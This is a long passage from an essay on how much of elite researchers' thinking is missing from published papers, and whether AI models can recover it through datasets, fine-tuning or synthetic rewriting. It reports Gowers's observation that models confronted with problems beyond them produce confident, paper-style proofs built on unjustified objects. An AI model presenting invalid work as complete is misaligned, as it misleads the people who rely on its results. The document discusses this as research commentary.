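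A reader who followed the published account would have made a different vaccine from the one Pasteur used. It would have worked eventually, since Pasteur did get the oxygen method going, so the paper had some use as a recipe. But it would have taught the reader nothing about what a great scientist did when a deadline was close and his favourite method wasn't ready. His decision wasn't admirable, but an imitator would have to predict decisions like it.

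### Why scientists write papers this way

In 1963 the biologist Peter Medawar, who had shared the 1960 Nobel Prize in medicine, gave a BBC radio talk that asked whether the scientific paper is a fraud. He was objecting to the standard order of introduction, methods, results and then discussion, not accusing scientists of making up their results. An author who follows that order has to pretend to have gathered the facts with an open mind and interpreted them afterward. Medawar thought that scientists start with a guess and use it to decide which observations are worth making. He suggested putting the discussion first.

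Faraday's unfinished draft supports him at least on the order. Faraday described the instrument first, wrote the introduction afterwards, and then numbered the paragraphs so that the introduction came first. A research group in California did much the same in the 2020s, writing up its tests, then the design of its system, and finishing the introduction last.

Medawar blames a mistaken theory of how science works. Samsonau (2026), in *Visible, Trackable, Forkable*, gives a more practical explanation. Programmers fix a bug, keep a record of the fix and move on, but scientists have few options between a short correction that readers may miss and a retraction that can damage a career, so they have good reason to present a clean story. Samsonau admits that the finished paper made sense when printing was expensive and research was slower. He is arguing for a reform and makes the old system sound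 worse than it is, since most readers of a paper want the result and would be annoyed to get eight years of wrong turns with it. But the incentive he describes is real, and probably strongest for famous scientists, who have the most to lose.

### Results that nobody writes up

Papers also leave out whole projects. This is hard to measure because nobody knows how many projects there were. In 2014 Annie Franco, Neil Malhotra and Gabor Simonovits got around this by using a programme funded by the US National Science Foundation, which selects survey experiments proposed by social scientists and runs them on a representative sample of Americans. The programme keeps a list of every study it runs, so they could find out what happened to all 221.

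Studies with strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than studies that found no effect. Most of this gap arose before any journal was involved, because researchers were 60 percentage points more likely to write up a strong result. This is the source of Lee's figure that about two-thirds of the null results were never written up. The researchers didn't write them up because they expected a rejection or lost interest, and they moved on to other work.

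All 221 proposals had passed a review, so these weren't careless studies that deserved to go unreported. But they were survey experiments by social scientists, few of them elite in the sense used here, so the findings may not carry over to physics or mathematics. In mathematics, the equivalent of a null result is an approach that didn't work, and hardly anyone writes a paper about that. The share never written up is probably greater than two-thirds, though nobody keeps a list of the approaches mathematicians try.

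The missing text is also hard to recover later. Researchers never wrote manuscripts for two-thirds of those null results, so all that remains is a proposal, a data file and whatever they remember.

### Thirteen papers in Nature

Papers leave gaps even where the project succeeded and the authors tried to explain their method. In *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for such gaps by having AI agents reproduce astronomy papers from the text and the public data. Separate agents read the paper, planned the analysis, wrote and ran the code, checked the output and settled disagreements. The researchers began with a 2022 paper on the old stars at the centre of the Milky Way and then took thirteen papers from *Nature*. Two models processed each of the thirteen, and a human expert reviewed every gap that remained.

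A paper failed the audit if reproducing its published number required the agents to make at least one choice that the text didn't settle. Eleven of the thirteen failed. In one, the number of simulated universes was 330 in the main text, 1,000 in one figure and 200 in another. Several others omitted the settings of the software that fitted the model to the data.

To find out how much such choices matter, Wang and colleagues went back to the Milky Way paper, which reported that a group of old stars is spread over about 2.7 kiloparsecs, or 9,000 light years. There were three reasonable ways to choose the stars, two ways to treat the region near the plane of the galaxy, and two ways to treat a small known error in the satellite's distance measurements. The agents ran all twelve combinations and got answers from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs. Only one combination gave the published value.

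The paper included the correction for the satellite's error. The agents had read it, but they didn't realise that it belonged in this calculation until they saw how much difference it made. An experienced astronomer would probably have made the connection immediately, so the authors could reasonably leave it to their readers. Some of what a paper leaves out is therefore common knowledge in the field, which an imitator could learn from textbooks or other papers. Choices that only the authors could explain are harder to recover. Wang and colleagues don't separate these two kinds of omission.

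The count of eleven out of thirteen is also uncertain. Some of the flagged gaps come from converting the papers to plain text. For instance, the agents questioned whether "1,0243" meant 1024³, which is obvious on the printed page. Wang and colleagues marked the items they couldn't settle as unverified and warned that a flagged gap is not an error. The sample is small, and another team might classify the papers differently. Their own manuscript still has a placeholder where the names of the models should be. Still, the result is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that machine-learning papers fully specified 45.4% of requirements. Astronomers share their data more than most scientists do, so papers in other fields may have more gaps.

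### What today's researchers leave in public

Since the 1990s, researchers have done much of their work on computers, and a lot of what they once scribbled on paper is now stored in files. Far less of it is public.

The best public record of elite mathematicians at work is probably the Polymath Project. In January 2009 the British mathematician Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, used his blog to invite anyone with something to say to help solve a problem about patterns that are bound to appear when one colours the cells of a grid. According to Hartnett's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*, dozens of mathematicians wrote thousands of comments and had a proof after a few months. Terence Tao, also a Fields medallist, took part from the start. Fifteen more projects followed over the next decade, and Tao led some of them.

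Unlike Wiles's paper, the comments show people proposing things that fail and others explaining why, in order and with dates. But Tao looked for problems that break into smaller pieces people can work on in parallel, and solitary work like Wiles's would look quite different. People also tend to think a little before posting to an audience that includes two Fields medallists.

When the same mathematicians work in the usual way, less of the work is public. In 2023 Gowers, Tao, Ben Green and Freddie Manners proved a conjecture about sets of numbers that have unusually few different sums. They worked on it together through the summer and posted the paper on 9 November. Four days later, Tao opened a public discussion and invited volunteers to help translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. That discussion is an excellent record of how people formalise a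 proof, but it doesn't show how the four mathematicians found this one, which is the part an imitator would most like to see. Even Tao, who works in public more than almost anyone of his standing, did that part privately with his three colleagues.

Preprint servers also record how papers change. arXiv keeps every version of a paper that its authors post and makes them all public, so a reader can see authors fix an error or strengthen a theorem. But the first version is usually a finished paper, so the versions don't show the research that led to it. Public laboratory notebooks would be better, but few exist. *Open notebook science*, an online encyclopedia entry, mentions a group of people who keep them that had 126 active members in January 2018, out of millions of working scientists.

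Private version histories record much more of the revision process than arXiv does. In *The Paper Behind the Paper*, the head of a research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, analysed six of the group's computer-science papers. The group writes in Overleaf, an online editor that saves every change. The six papers went through eight submissions and more than 7,600 recorded edits. The median share of sentences that survived from one major version to the next was 0%. In one case, the senior author kept none of the 54 sentences in a student's section. One introduction went through seven versions, with almost nothing carried over from one to the next.

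Going by those figures, a paper's discarded drafts can easily be several times as long as the paper, but most of the edits are about presentation. One of the six papers was rejected by two conferences, and between submissions the system it described barely changed, while the argument for why anyone should care changed completely. The group's head thinks, though, that finding the right way to present a system is part of finding out what it is. The edit histories also lack the reasons for the changes. The senior author rewrote sections in the last days before a deadline and rarely explained why, so the students saw only the new text.

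The group published the analysis but not the drafts, and almost all research groups keep their drafts private. Nothing indicates that the group's members are elite researchers in any of the three senses used here. Of the six papers, three were accepted, one was rejected and two were still under review. Samsonau points out that no major research programme has a public history like those of open software projects. Of these public records, only Polymath and a few blogs clearly contain much writing by people who would be on a list of the best thousand researchers.

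### An estimate

This section gives rough estimates of the share of text that records the work itself, both in the archives of researchers who worked on paper and in what today's researchers have put on the open web.

Most great researchers, unlike Faraday and Newton, left few notebooks or none. If one in ten left a process record as long as Faraday's diary, a million words, and the rest left nothing, the average would be 100,000 words per person. The earlier estimate of a researcher's published text was 230,000 words, so process records would make up about 30% of the total. That share would be 8% if only one in fifty left such a record, and 59% if one in three did.

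Most of this text, like Millikan's notebooks, is on paper or in photographs. If a tenth of it exists as machine-readable text, the middle estimate drops from 30% to 4%.

If about 42% of the same thousand researchers' papers are free to read today, as in engineering, their public papers contain roughly 100 million words. To estimate how much public text records the work itself, suppose that the sixteen Polymath projects had 2,000 comments each, at 100 words a comment. That is 3.2 million words, and if elite mathematicians wrote a third of them, about a million are theirs. If another twenty of the thousand have each put 100,000 words of unfinished work on a blog, that adds 2 million. Text that records the work is then about 3% of the total. The share could be 0.3% if the later Polymath projects were much quieter than the first and the blogs are mostly polished explanations. Counting the changes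 between arXiv versions might bring the share up to 5%.

| Estimated process share | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-digital archives, everything that survives | 8% | 30% | 59% |
| Pre-digital archives, only what a model can read | 1% | 4% | 13% |
| Public text by today's researchers | 0.3% | 3% | 5% |

In the middle case, today's thousand best researchers have together left about 3 million words of public records of their research process, or roughly 4 million tokens. That is about forty times the length of Wiles's paper and three times the length of Faraday's diary. The total excludes saved histories of computer code, which are far larger but mostly record programming.

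The weakest input for the archives is the proportion of researchers who left a substantial record, which is a guess. The published total is also unreliable, because it comes from modern laureates, who write their papers with co-authors. If earlier researchers published as much of their own text as Faraday did, the middle estimate for everything that survives would fall from 30% to 11%. For today's public text, the weakest input is the number of elite researchers who do unfinished work on blogs. Twenty is a guess, and a few very active people could double the total amount of such text. The 3% also shouldn't be applied to every field, since nearly all of that text is mathematics. In chemistry and biology, where laboratories and companies own the notebooks and have reasons to keep them private, the public process share for elite researchers is probably close to zero.

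## The view that learning from published work leads to a plateau

Timothy Gowers started the Polymath Project, the source of about a third of those 3 million public words. He has also made the strongest case that the rest of the literature is poor teaching material. His September 2025 blog post, *Creating a database of motivated proofs*, argues that AI in mathematics is held back more by the wrong kind of data than by a lack of data.

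He starts his argument by noting that papers leave out some of the thinking behind them. This often does no harm, because the missing thinking is standard and the intended reader can supply it. But in a long proof, the reader may have to absorb definitions and lemmas that appear without explanation and become useful only much later. Mathematicians call this pulling a rabbit out of a hat.

Gowers then says that when a language model is asked to prove something too hard for it, it often writes something in the style of a paper instead of giving up. It introduces an unexplained object and argues that the object does its job. The object doesn't, but the reader finds this out only by checking the details. A wrong object with a wrong justification looks much like a right one, especially if the justification skips steps, so a system that learns from the statistics of text has no easy way to tell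 them apart.

He thinks that such text suits a way of working he calls *guess and check*. The model makes the most intelligent guess it can, checks whether it has the right properties, and if not, guesses again until it gets lucky. Mathematicians study why a guess failed and change it accordingly, and they often rule out many possibilities before guessing at all. For example, someone who needs a group (a collection of operations that one can combine and undo) might notice that no Abelian group, where the order of the operations makes no difference, can have the property they want. They would then search only among non-Abelian groups, but would probably not mention this in the paper. Mathematicians seem to guess and check too because their papers contain only the guess that worked.

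Guess and check works well for a model that has read a huge number of proofs. Gowers was often surprised by how easily models found objects with hard-to-satisfy properties, but he had the impression that they were using techniques they had seen before. He predicted that models would plateau if developers kept to current approaches. They would become very good at questions that an expert with good instincts finds reasonably straightforward, but would struggle with research-level problems, which are almost by definition not straightforward for experts. He allowed that a model might sometimes spot an easy argument the experts had missed. He also thought that much of this applied to systems that learn by reinforcement learning, for slightly different reasons.

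The prediction did badly in 2026, when AI systems solved major open problems, but Gowers could still be right about what models learn from papers. His evidence is what he has seen models do, which could have other explanations. For example, if reinforcement learning rewards answers that look confident and complete, it could also produce wrong proofs in the style of a paper, whatever the pretraining text was like.

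### One proof, written twice

*Data for Mathematical Copilots*, by Frieder, Bayer, Gowers and colleagues (2024), gives some short examples of what papers omit. One concerns the theorem that if a number x gives 0 when multiplied by itself enough times, then 1 + x has an inverse, a number y with (1 + x)y = 1. In ordinary arithmetic only x = 0 does this, but on a clock with eight hours, where 8 counts as 0, 2 × 2 × 2 = 0. If x = 2, then 1 + x = 3, and the inverse of 3 is 3 itself, because 3 × 3 = 9, which counts as 1.

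A textbook would prove it roughly like this:

> Suppose xʳ = 0. Let y = 1 − x + x² − … ± xʳ⁻¹. Then (1 + x)y = 1 ± xʳ = 1, so y is the inverse of 1 + x.

The same proof, as someone might find it, is longer. The words in bold are missing from the textbook version.

> Suppose xʳ = 0. **We only have 1 and x to build the inverse y from, so try y = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₘxᵐ, where the a's are whole numbers. Then (1 + x)y = a₀ + (a₁ + a₀)x + (a₂ + a₁)x² + … + (aₘ + aₘ₋₁)xᵐ + aₘxᵐ⁺¹. This has to equal 1, so a₀ should be 1 and every other coefficient should be 0. That gives a₁ = −1, a₂ = 1, and so on, with alternating signs. The last coefficient, aₘ, should also be 0, but it is 1 or −1, so this fails. But we haven't used xʳ = 0 yet. If m = r − 1, the last term is a multiple of xʳ, so it is 0 whatever its coefficient.** Let y = 1 − x + x² − … ± xʳ⁻¹. Then (1 + x)y = 1 ± xʳ = 1, so y is the inverse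 of 1 + x.

A model trained on the textbook proof has to predict every token of it, including those right after "y =", so training makes the model more likely to write down the whole formula at once. The model never has to predict the bold part, which is several times as long as the textbook proof. The bold part includes the point where the attempt fails and the search for an assumption that hasn't been used yet. Searching for an unused assumption is a useful habit in almost any proof.

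An earlier note, *What library reasoning is acceptable in a motivated proof?* (Gowers, 2022), gave a test for rabbits that picks out the same spot. A clear case is a step that satisfies a "there exists" statement with something not in any sense present in the problem so far. The problem contains 1, x and r, and the formula for y is new. A *motivated proof* shows the reader where each such step came from. The idea goes back to the mathematician George Pólya, who showed in 1949 that a correct proof can still fail to satisfy its reader. *Motivated Proofs* (Morris) adds that readers want to see where the steps come from, as well as that they are correct and how they advance the argument.

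The example is a little unfair to models, since the formula for y is standard and plenty of lecture notes explain it. The version with the bold text is also tidier than real rough work, because its author already knew the answer. The omission matters more for a new idea that only a few people have had.

Gowers's own example is the cap-set problem, which the card game Set illustrates. Each card has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature comes in three versions, which makes 81 cards. Three cards form a set if, in every feature, they are all the same or all different. At most 20 cards can be laid out with no set among them. Mathematicians wanted to know how the largest collection without a set grows as features are added. In 2016 Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt proved that it becomes an exponentially small fraction of the deck, a far stronger result than any before it.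 Their proof uses polynomials in a way that Gowers describes as magic-seeming.

They took the idea from a paper by Ernie Croot, Vsevolod Lev and Péter Pál Pach on a closely related problem. It appears there in the statement of Lemma 1, with no preparation except a remark in the introduction that the paper uses "the polynomial method". Roughly, if a polynomial of low degree is zero at the difference between any two distinct points of a large enough set, then it is also zero at the origin. A model trained on the paper can learn the lemma and, with enough similar examples, when to use it, but it can't learn from the paper what made Croot, Lev and Pach think of it.

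### Results as training data

Frieder and colleagues make the same complaint about purpose-built datasets. Most of these pair a question with an answer or a theorem with its proof, and they hardly cover the other things mathematicians do, such as looking for counterexamples, spotting analogies with other theorems or choosing good definitions. For instance, to find out how fast the solution of an equation can grow, mathematicians often pick a quantity resembling energy and bound how fast it changes. They typically try several such quantities, but the paper contains only the one that worked. Models also train on blogs and question-and-answer sites that describe such work, but Frieder and colleagues think models learn it only weakly from them because their quality is uneven.

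Most of the paper is argument, but it includes a small test. The researchers asked two models from 2024, o1-preview and Llama 3.2, for motivated proofs of five fairly elementary results. One was Cantor's theorem, that no rule matching each element of a set to one of its subsets can reach every subset. The proof needs an odd-looking subset, made up of the elements that don't belong to the subset the rule gives them. To introduce it, o1-preview wrote that "an important question arises", followed by exactly the question that leads to that subset. Llama 3.2 wrote that an element both belonged and didn't belong to its subset, and still arrived at the correct definition. Both models had probably learned the definition in training and made up a path to it.

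On one of the other results, o1-preview succeeded both times and Llama once. o1-preview also judged correctly whether somebody else's proof was motivated in 52 of 54 cases, so it seemed able to recognize a motivated proof but couldn't reliably write one. That fits Gowers's diagnosis, though Frieder and colleagues call the test preliminary, and both models are now old.

4gravitons' *Hypothesis* (2026), a physics blog post, makes the same complaint. It discusses a case in which physicists studying particle collisions found that a quantity many would have expected to be zero wasn't. They had messy formulas for small numbers of particles, and an OpenAI model found a simple one for any number and proved it. People had found the interesting question, and the blogger suspects that models will struggle to find such questions. In the blogger's account, people come up with original ideas by recombining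 existing ones almost at random and then filtering them through years of experience. A machine could do this too, except that scientists don't write down how they do it. Students have the same problem, so their success depends heavily on good mentors.

The post contains no experiment. Its comparison with students supports Gowers by suggesting that reading papers is a poor way to learn research. But students do learn to do research without an archive of great mathematicians' failed attempts, mostly by working on problems while somebody corrects them.

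### Publication bias

Outside mathematics, the missing failures could also give a model wrong beliefs about how often ideas work. Lee reports that 96% of standard psychology papers had a positive result, compared with only 44% of Registered Reports, which a journal agrees to publish whatever the outcome. Lee expects a model trained on the standard papers to overestimate projects' chances of success, and suggests an experiment to check this but didn't run it. Researchers would give models the starting details of several hundred finished clinical trials, ask for each trial's chance of success and compare the answers with what happened.

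In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) defines the "null result gap" as the share of published claims that the literature presents as successful, minus the share that are true or hold up when others repeat the work. Chauhan puts these shares at about 92% and 36% in psychology, which gives a gap of 0.56. AI systems that do research would then widen the gap by a factor of 1.4 when they search for papers, 1.3 when they summarise them and 1.2 when they grade the results, or about 2.18 combined.

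Chauhan chose and rounded the three factors with loose support from other studies, and nobody measured them on a working system. Multiplying them by the gap gives 1.22, which is impossible for a difference between two proportions, so Chauhan has to treat it as an index with no exact meaning. The direction is plausible, but the size is unknown. Chauhan also concedes that the gap may be much smaller in parts of mathematics, which is reasonable because a published theorem is nearly always true.

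Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) also tested whether models are too optimistic about research. For *SoundnessBench*, they turned 1,099 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, back into proposals by removing the results. On average, twelve models approved 74% of the proposals from papers that reviewers had given low scores for soundness. When told to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong, the models approved only 20% of the weak proposals, but also only 36% of the good ones. Machine-learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals without seeing the results, and the models approved 65% of those the researchers thought unsound.

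In one family of models, Ho and colleagues compared a base model with a version trained to follow instructions, and the two made similar mistakes, as one would expect if the optimism came from the pretraining text. But nobody varied that text, and a simpler explanation is that many flaws are hard to see. When Ho and colleagues planted a severe mismatch between the hypothesis and the experiment in sound proposals, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%.

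A test in biology found the opposite bias. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave models evidence from published studies and asked for the probability that a related hypothesis was true, for example that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene. Half the hypotheses were true. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave probabilities that were too low on the whole, and their forecasts scored no better than answering 50% every time. This doesn't cleanly refute Lee, because the researchers chose the even split. A model that reasonably expects most drugs to have no effect on most genes will look too pessimistic on such a test. Telling the models about the split helped only modestly, though.

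*OptimismBench* (2026) tested whether models favour good outcomes over bad ones when they estimate probabilities in general. It compared eleven base models with the chatbots that developers had made from them. The extra training reduced this bias in all five Qwen pairs and increased it in all four Llama pairs. So a chatbot's optimism depends a good deal on what its developer did after pretraining, and the skew in the literature can't be the whole explanation.

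To test directly whether models inherit publication bias, researchers could train two models on the same text, add failed results to the training data of one, and compare their forecasts. Neither Lee nor Chauhan did this, and it wasn't part of the three experiments, so the claim is still a guess.

### Predicting a text and imitating its author

The main reply to this view is that a model may learn more from finished text than the text contains. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) makes this argument against the idea that a model trained on human writing can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Anyone can write such a list by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. But a model reads the product first, so it has to factor it to predict the next numbers, which is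 far harder. Similarly, a researcher reports what an experiment found, while the model has to predict the result before reading it.

In the proof above, the textbook author worked out y beforehand and only had to copy it. A model that gives the right formula a high probability must either remember it or have some way of working it out. So training pushes a model towards something like the bold text at the point where the author introduces y without explanation, even though the textbook leaves that text out. The claim that finished proofs *can't* teach a model how to find proofs is therefore wrong.

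It's less clear how much models learn this way. Commenters on the post objected that we can't infer much about what a real model learns from what training would reward in a perfect predictor. No model will learn to factor huge numbers as it predicts tokens, however many lists of primes it's trained on. Yudkowsky points out that people often spend hours or days crafting a text, while a model has to predict each token in a fixed number of steps, which he put at about 200 for GPT-4. He offers this as a sign of how demanding the task is, but it is also a reason to expect models to fail at it. Wiles spent several months on the prime 2 before he switched to 3. A model has only its fixed number of steps to predict the "3" in that sentence, and it can do well enough by learning that number theorists like small primes, or by remembering the paper.

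The small amount of elite text adds to the problem. The papers of a thousand elite researchers come to about 300 million tokens, which is at most 0.003% of a 10-trillion-token training set. If learning to think like these people made each of their tokens a tenth of a bit easier to predict, the average error over the whole set would fall by three millionths of a bit. Learning more football results might well reduce the error by more, and training adjusts the weights towards whatever reduces it most. For the thirty best researchers alone, the gain would be about thirty times smaller.

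A developer can fine-tune a model on elite papers alone, so that they no longer compete with unrelated text, such as writing about football. But thirty researchers wrote only about 9 million tokens, and memorising much of that may be easier for a large model than learning how the researchers thought. The model also still has to predict each token in the same fixed number of steps.

The reply works much better for skills that many researchers share. Solving for unknown coefficients helps a model predict a very large number of papers, most of them by unexceptional researchers, so much of the mathematical literature trains the model to do it. This probably explains a good part of models' ability at mathematics. But an idea like the one in Croot, Lev and Pach's lemma is new in only one paper. A model can predict later restatements by remembering the lemma, which is easier than being able to think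 of it. Pretraining on finished text should therefore teach the common methods fairly well, but teach much less about what sets the best researchers apart.

Gowers still held to the diagnosis in 2026. That March, in his Cambridge talk *Towards a database of motivated proofs*, he described his group's project to collect proofs that show where their ideas came from. In an August post, he added a second reason why models might lack what he calls a nose, the sense of when an approach is getting somewhere and when to drop it. According to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*, he argued that a system fast enough to try everything gains little from learning what to skip. If that is right, even a model that gets very good at finding ideas that seem to come from nowhere may never search the way a great mathematician does. Gowers will accept that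 models have cleared the hurdle when one produces a proof as surprising as the cap-set proof was in 2016.

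## The view that the existing record can be made to go further

A mathematician reading Croot, Lev and Pach's paper can learn more from Lemma 1 than the page states by stopping to work out why anyone would have wanted such a statement. A model in ordinary pretraining does not stop to do this. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) describes written text as the compressed result of a much longer thought process. It suggests that people learn so much from so few papers because they partly reconstruct that process as they read.

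If that is right, a developer can do more with the 9 million tokens from the thirty best researchers, or the 300 million from a thousand, than train on them as written. The developer can train more heavily on the best text, rewrite the text at much greater length, or have a model write down the reasoning that the researchers left out.

### Repetition and selection

The simplest way to give elite text more influence is to train on it many times, but this works badly. Ruan and colleagues trained TinyLlama, a small model with 1.1 billion weights, on 480 million tokens of mathematical web pages, repeated up to sixteen times. It then solved 5.74% of the problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions, compared with 11.18% after the same amount of training on pages that were all different.

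In the Stanford thesis *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026) trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights directly on a far smaller collection, 1.3 million tokens of articles and short books. The model then answered questions about these texts worse than it had before. Yang suggests that heavy training on such narrow text may have damaged the model's general English, and that each fact appeared in too few forms for the model to learn it properly. The thirty best researchers left only about seven times as much text, so simply fine-tuning a model on their collected works might well make it worse.

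Small training sets can work very well when the examples have the right form. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) started with tens of millions of mathematics problems. They dropped those that a small mathematical model could solve in a few tries, then those that the best reasoning models solved too often, and chose from the rest to cover many areas of mathematics. This left 817 problems, each with a detailed solution. The model they fine-tuned on them scored 57.1% on AIME, an exam for strong American secondary-school students, and 94.8% on MATH. An earlier model, fine-tuned on about a hundred times as many examples, had scored 6.5% and 59.2%.

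Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, did much the same with 1,000 questions, which they chose from a pool of 59,000 for difficulty, variety and quality. A Google model, Gemini Thinking Experimental, wrote out the reasoning for each one. The team then used these examples to fine-tune an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, for 26 minutes on sixteen chips. Yang compares the result with a model that learned from 800,000 examples by R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

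| Model | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before fine-tuning | none | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1-32B | 1,000 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 59.6% |
| Model fine-tuned on R1's reasoning | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |

On the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME exams, s1 went from 8 right answers to 15. It got 17 right when Muennighoff and colleagues made it reason longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop.

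The model was already solving 84% of the MATH problems before it saw any of the 1,000 examples in the s1 set. Nobody could learn that much mathematics from 1,000 questions, so Yang concludes that the model must already have had the ability and that fine-tuning only brought it out. The best evidence for this is that the training worked even though around half of the answers in the set are wrong. The examples seem to have taught the model to reason at length before answering.

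Ye and colleagues go further and expect that a few good examples could activate any reasoning ability, however complex, as long as pretraining has supplied the knowledge. For an imitator of great researchers, the difficulty would then lie in pretraining. A small set of examples could probably bring out the methods that many researchers share, but not an ability that pretraining barely taught.

It also isn't clear that a thousand examples are enough even for exam questions. Training on the whole pool of 59,000 brought no substantial gain over the chosen 1,000, but on one test the 95% interval for the difference ran from 13 points worse to 20 points better, so the comparison could have missed a large improvement. The model trained on 800,000 examples did much better on AIME, coming fairly close to the 79.8% scored by its teacher, R1, but not passing it.

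The s1 examples are also nearly the opposite of what great researchers left behind. They are long, include second thoughts, and reach a wrong answer half the time, whereas a great mathematician's papers are almost always correct and contain almost no second thoughts. So LIMO and s1 are a better argument for collecting a small number of records of how researchers work than for trying to learn more from finished papers.

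### Google DeepMind's Olympiad solutions

A selection of excellent human work also went into one of the best-known AI results of 2025. That July, a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest of very hard problems for secondary-school students from around the world. The Olympiad's coordinators graded its solutions and gave it 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal, which about 8% of contestants win. According to Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, the team trained the model with new reinforcement-learning techniques, gave it "access to a curated corpus of high-quality solutions", and added general tips on Olympiad problems to its instructions.

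The announcement doesn't explain what "access" means. The solutions may have been training text, or the model may have been able to look at them while it worked. The ambiguity matters less because Vinay Ramasesh, one of the researchers, said that a version without the Olympiad material or the special instructions also won gold, with the same score. The Decoder later added his statement to its article *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language*.

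OpenAI reported the same score that month. According to a post from OpenAI's side, copied to a forum for users of the Lean proof language (Lean Zulip Chat Archive, 2025), its work on general reasoning had involved collecting and training on high-quality mathematical data. The post doesn't give the amount of data or show how much it contributed to the score.

Olympiad solutions are about the most favourable case for this approach, because there are thousands of them, they are short, and experts have polished them for teaching. A model that trains on them does reach the level of the people who write them, or at least of the students who win gold. But if the same system reaches that level without them, they can't have been the main reason. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that winning gold was close to what AI systems could already do, since Google had announced in May that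 Gemini with Deep Think had solved a medium-hard problem from that year's American olympiad. The solutions may have contributed to the clarity that graders praised in Gemini's proofs, but nobody published a comparison.

### Rewriting a small collection

Yang starts from the failure with the 1.3 million tokens. A model learns linear algebra easily because the web explains it in thousands of ways, in lecture notes, forum answers and code, but it learns a rare subject badly because there may be only one textbook. Yang's remedy is *synthetic continued pretraining*, in which a model rewrites the small collection into a much larger and more varied one, and the learner trains on that as if it were ordinary pretraining text.

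Paraphrasing wasn't enough. Accuracy on the four-option multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%, improved only slowly as Yang added more paraphrases, and Yang stopped at 38 million tokens. The method that worked, EntiGraph, has two steps. A model first lists the people, things and ideas in a document. Then it takes two or three of them at a time and writes about how they relate in that document. For a linear-algebra textbook, the list might include "vector" and "linear space", and one generated text would explain how the two are related. A list of fifty items gives 1,225 pairs, so one short document can produce a great deal of text without much repetition.

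GPT-4 generated 455 million tokens of text from 265 articles and short books, about 350 times the length of the originals. Before training on this text, Llama 3 correctly answered 39.49% of 4,609 questions about the originals. After training, it answered 56.22% correctly without access to the originals. GPT-4, also without access to them, scored 51.30%. Each doubling of the generated text added roughly the same number of points, up to the full 455 million tokens.

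The original Llama 3 scored slightly higher, at 60.35%, when it could look up passages while answering. Combining the training with lookup gave 62.60%. GPT-4 scored 86.09% when given the whole article, so the training was far from a complete substitute for reading.

GPT-4 was much stronger than the learner, so the learner could have been learning from GPT-4's general ability as well as from the articles. Yang checked this by having a model of about the learner's strength write 334 million tokens of training text. The learner's scores were lower throughout but rose at the same rate, and at the end they beat GPT-4 answering from memory. This makes it likely that most of the gain came from the articles. In a second test, on 124,000 tokens of lecture transcripts from technical courses, accuracy rose from 48.26% to 53.87%.

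The rewritten text was fairly accurate. In the thesis's check of 150 random sentences, about half were matters of interpretation, and the articles supported 94.4% of the others. But the articles were stories and journalism, and Yang warns that a model may invent more when it rewrites a complex research paper.

Multiplying the thirty researchers' 9 million tokens by 350 would produce about 3 billion tokens. Doing the same for a thousand researchers would produce about 100 billion, raising their share of a 10-trillion-token training set from 0.003% to about 1%. Elite research would then have about as much text as some of the better-covered subjects on the web.

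But Yang's own mathematical explanation of the method suggests a limit. In a simplified model, a document is a set of known links between pairs of items, and generating text means following chains of links. If the document connects A with B in one place and B with C in another, the new text can connect A with C, which a model trained on the original would probably miss. As more text is generated, the share of pairs the learner knows levels off at the share connected by some chain in the original, so the method can never connect A with D if nothing in the document leads to D. In Wiles's paper a chain may well lead from an early definition to a late theorem, which is useful for someone learning the proof, but no chain leads to whatever Wiles tried and dropped in 1988.

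The questions in these tests were also about the content of the articles. A model could answer every question about Wiles's paper and still be unable to do good research, and Yang doesn't claim otherwise.

The thesis's second method needs no stronger teacher. A model finds pairs of related documents in its training set, such as a research paper and code that implements it, and learns to write one from the other. It then does this for the whole training set to produce new documents to train on. Yang compared this with repeating the original text, and with an ideal case in which the model could train on twenty times as much real text. The method captured about 43% of the gain that the extra real text would have brought for a model with 3 billion weights, and about 58% for one with 6 billion. Such a large gain without new information suggests that ordinary pretraining leaves much of the information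 in its text unused, though the method produces a better general model and not an imitator of a particular person.

### Guessing the thought behind a text

Ruan and colleagues try to supply what Gowers finds missing, by having a model guess it. Call a passage of text X and the unwritten thinking behind it Z. They treat the writer as someone who first has the thought and then writes text that depends on it, so the probability of the two together is

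p(Z, X) = p(Z) p(X | Z)

Here p(Z) is the probability of having the thought, and p(X | Z) is the probability of writing the text after having it. An ordinary language model learns only p(X), the probability of the text, which is the sum of p(Z) p(X | Z) over every thought that could have led to it. In the textbook proof that 1 + x has an inverse, X is the line that starts "Let y = 1 − x + x²", and Z is the attempt with unknown coefficients that produces it. The formula is hard to predict without Z but almost certain after it, and Z is a series of smaller steps, each of which the model has some chance of predicting.

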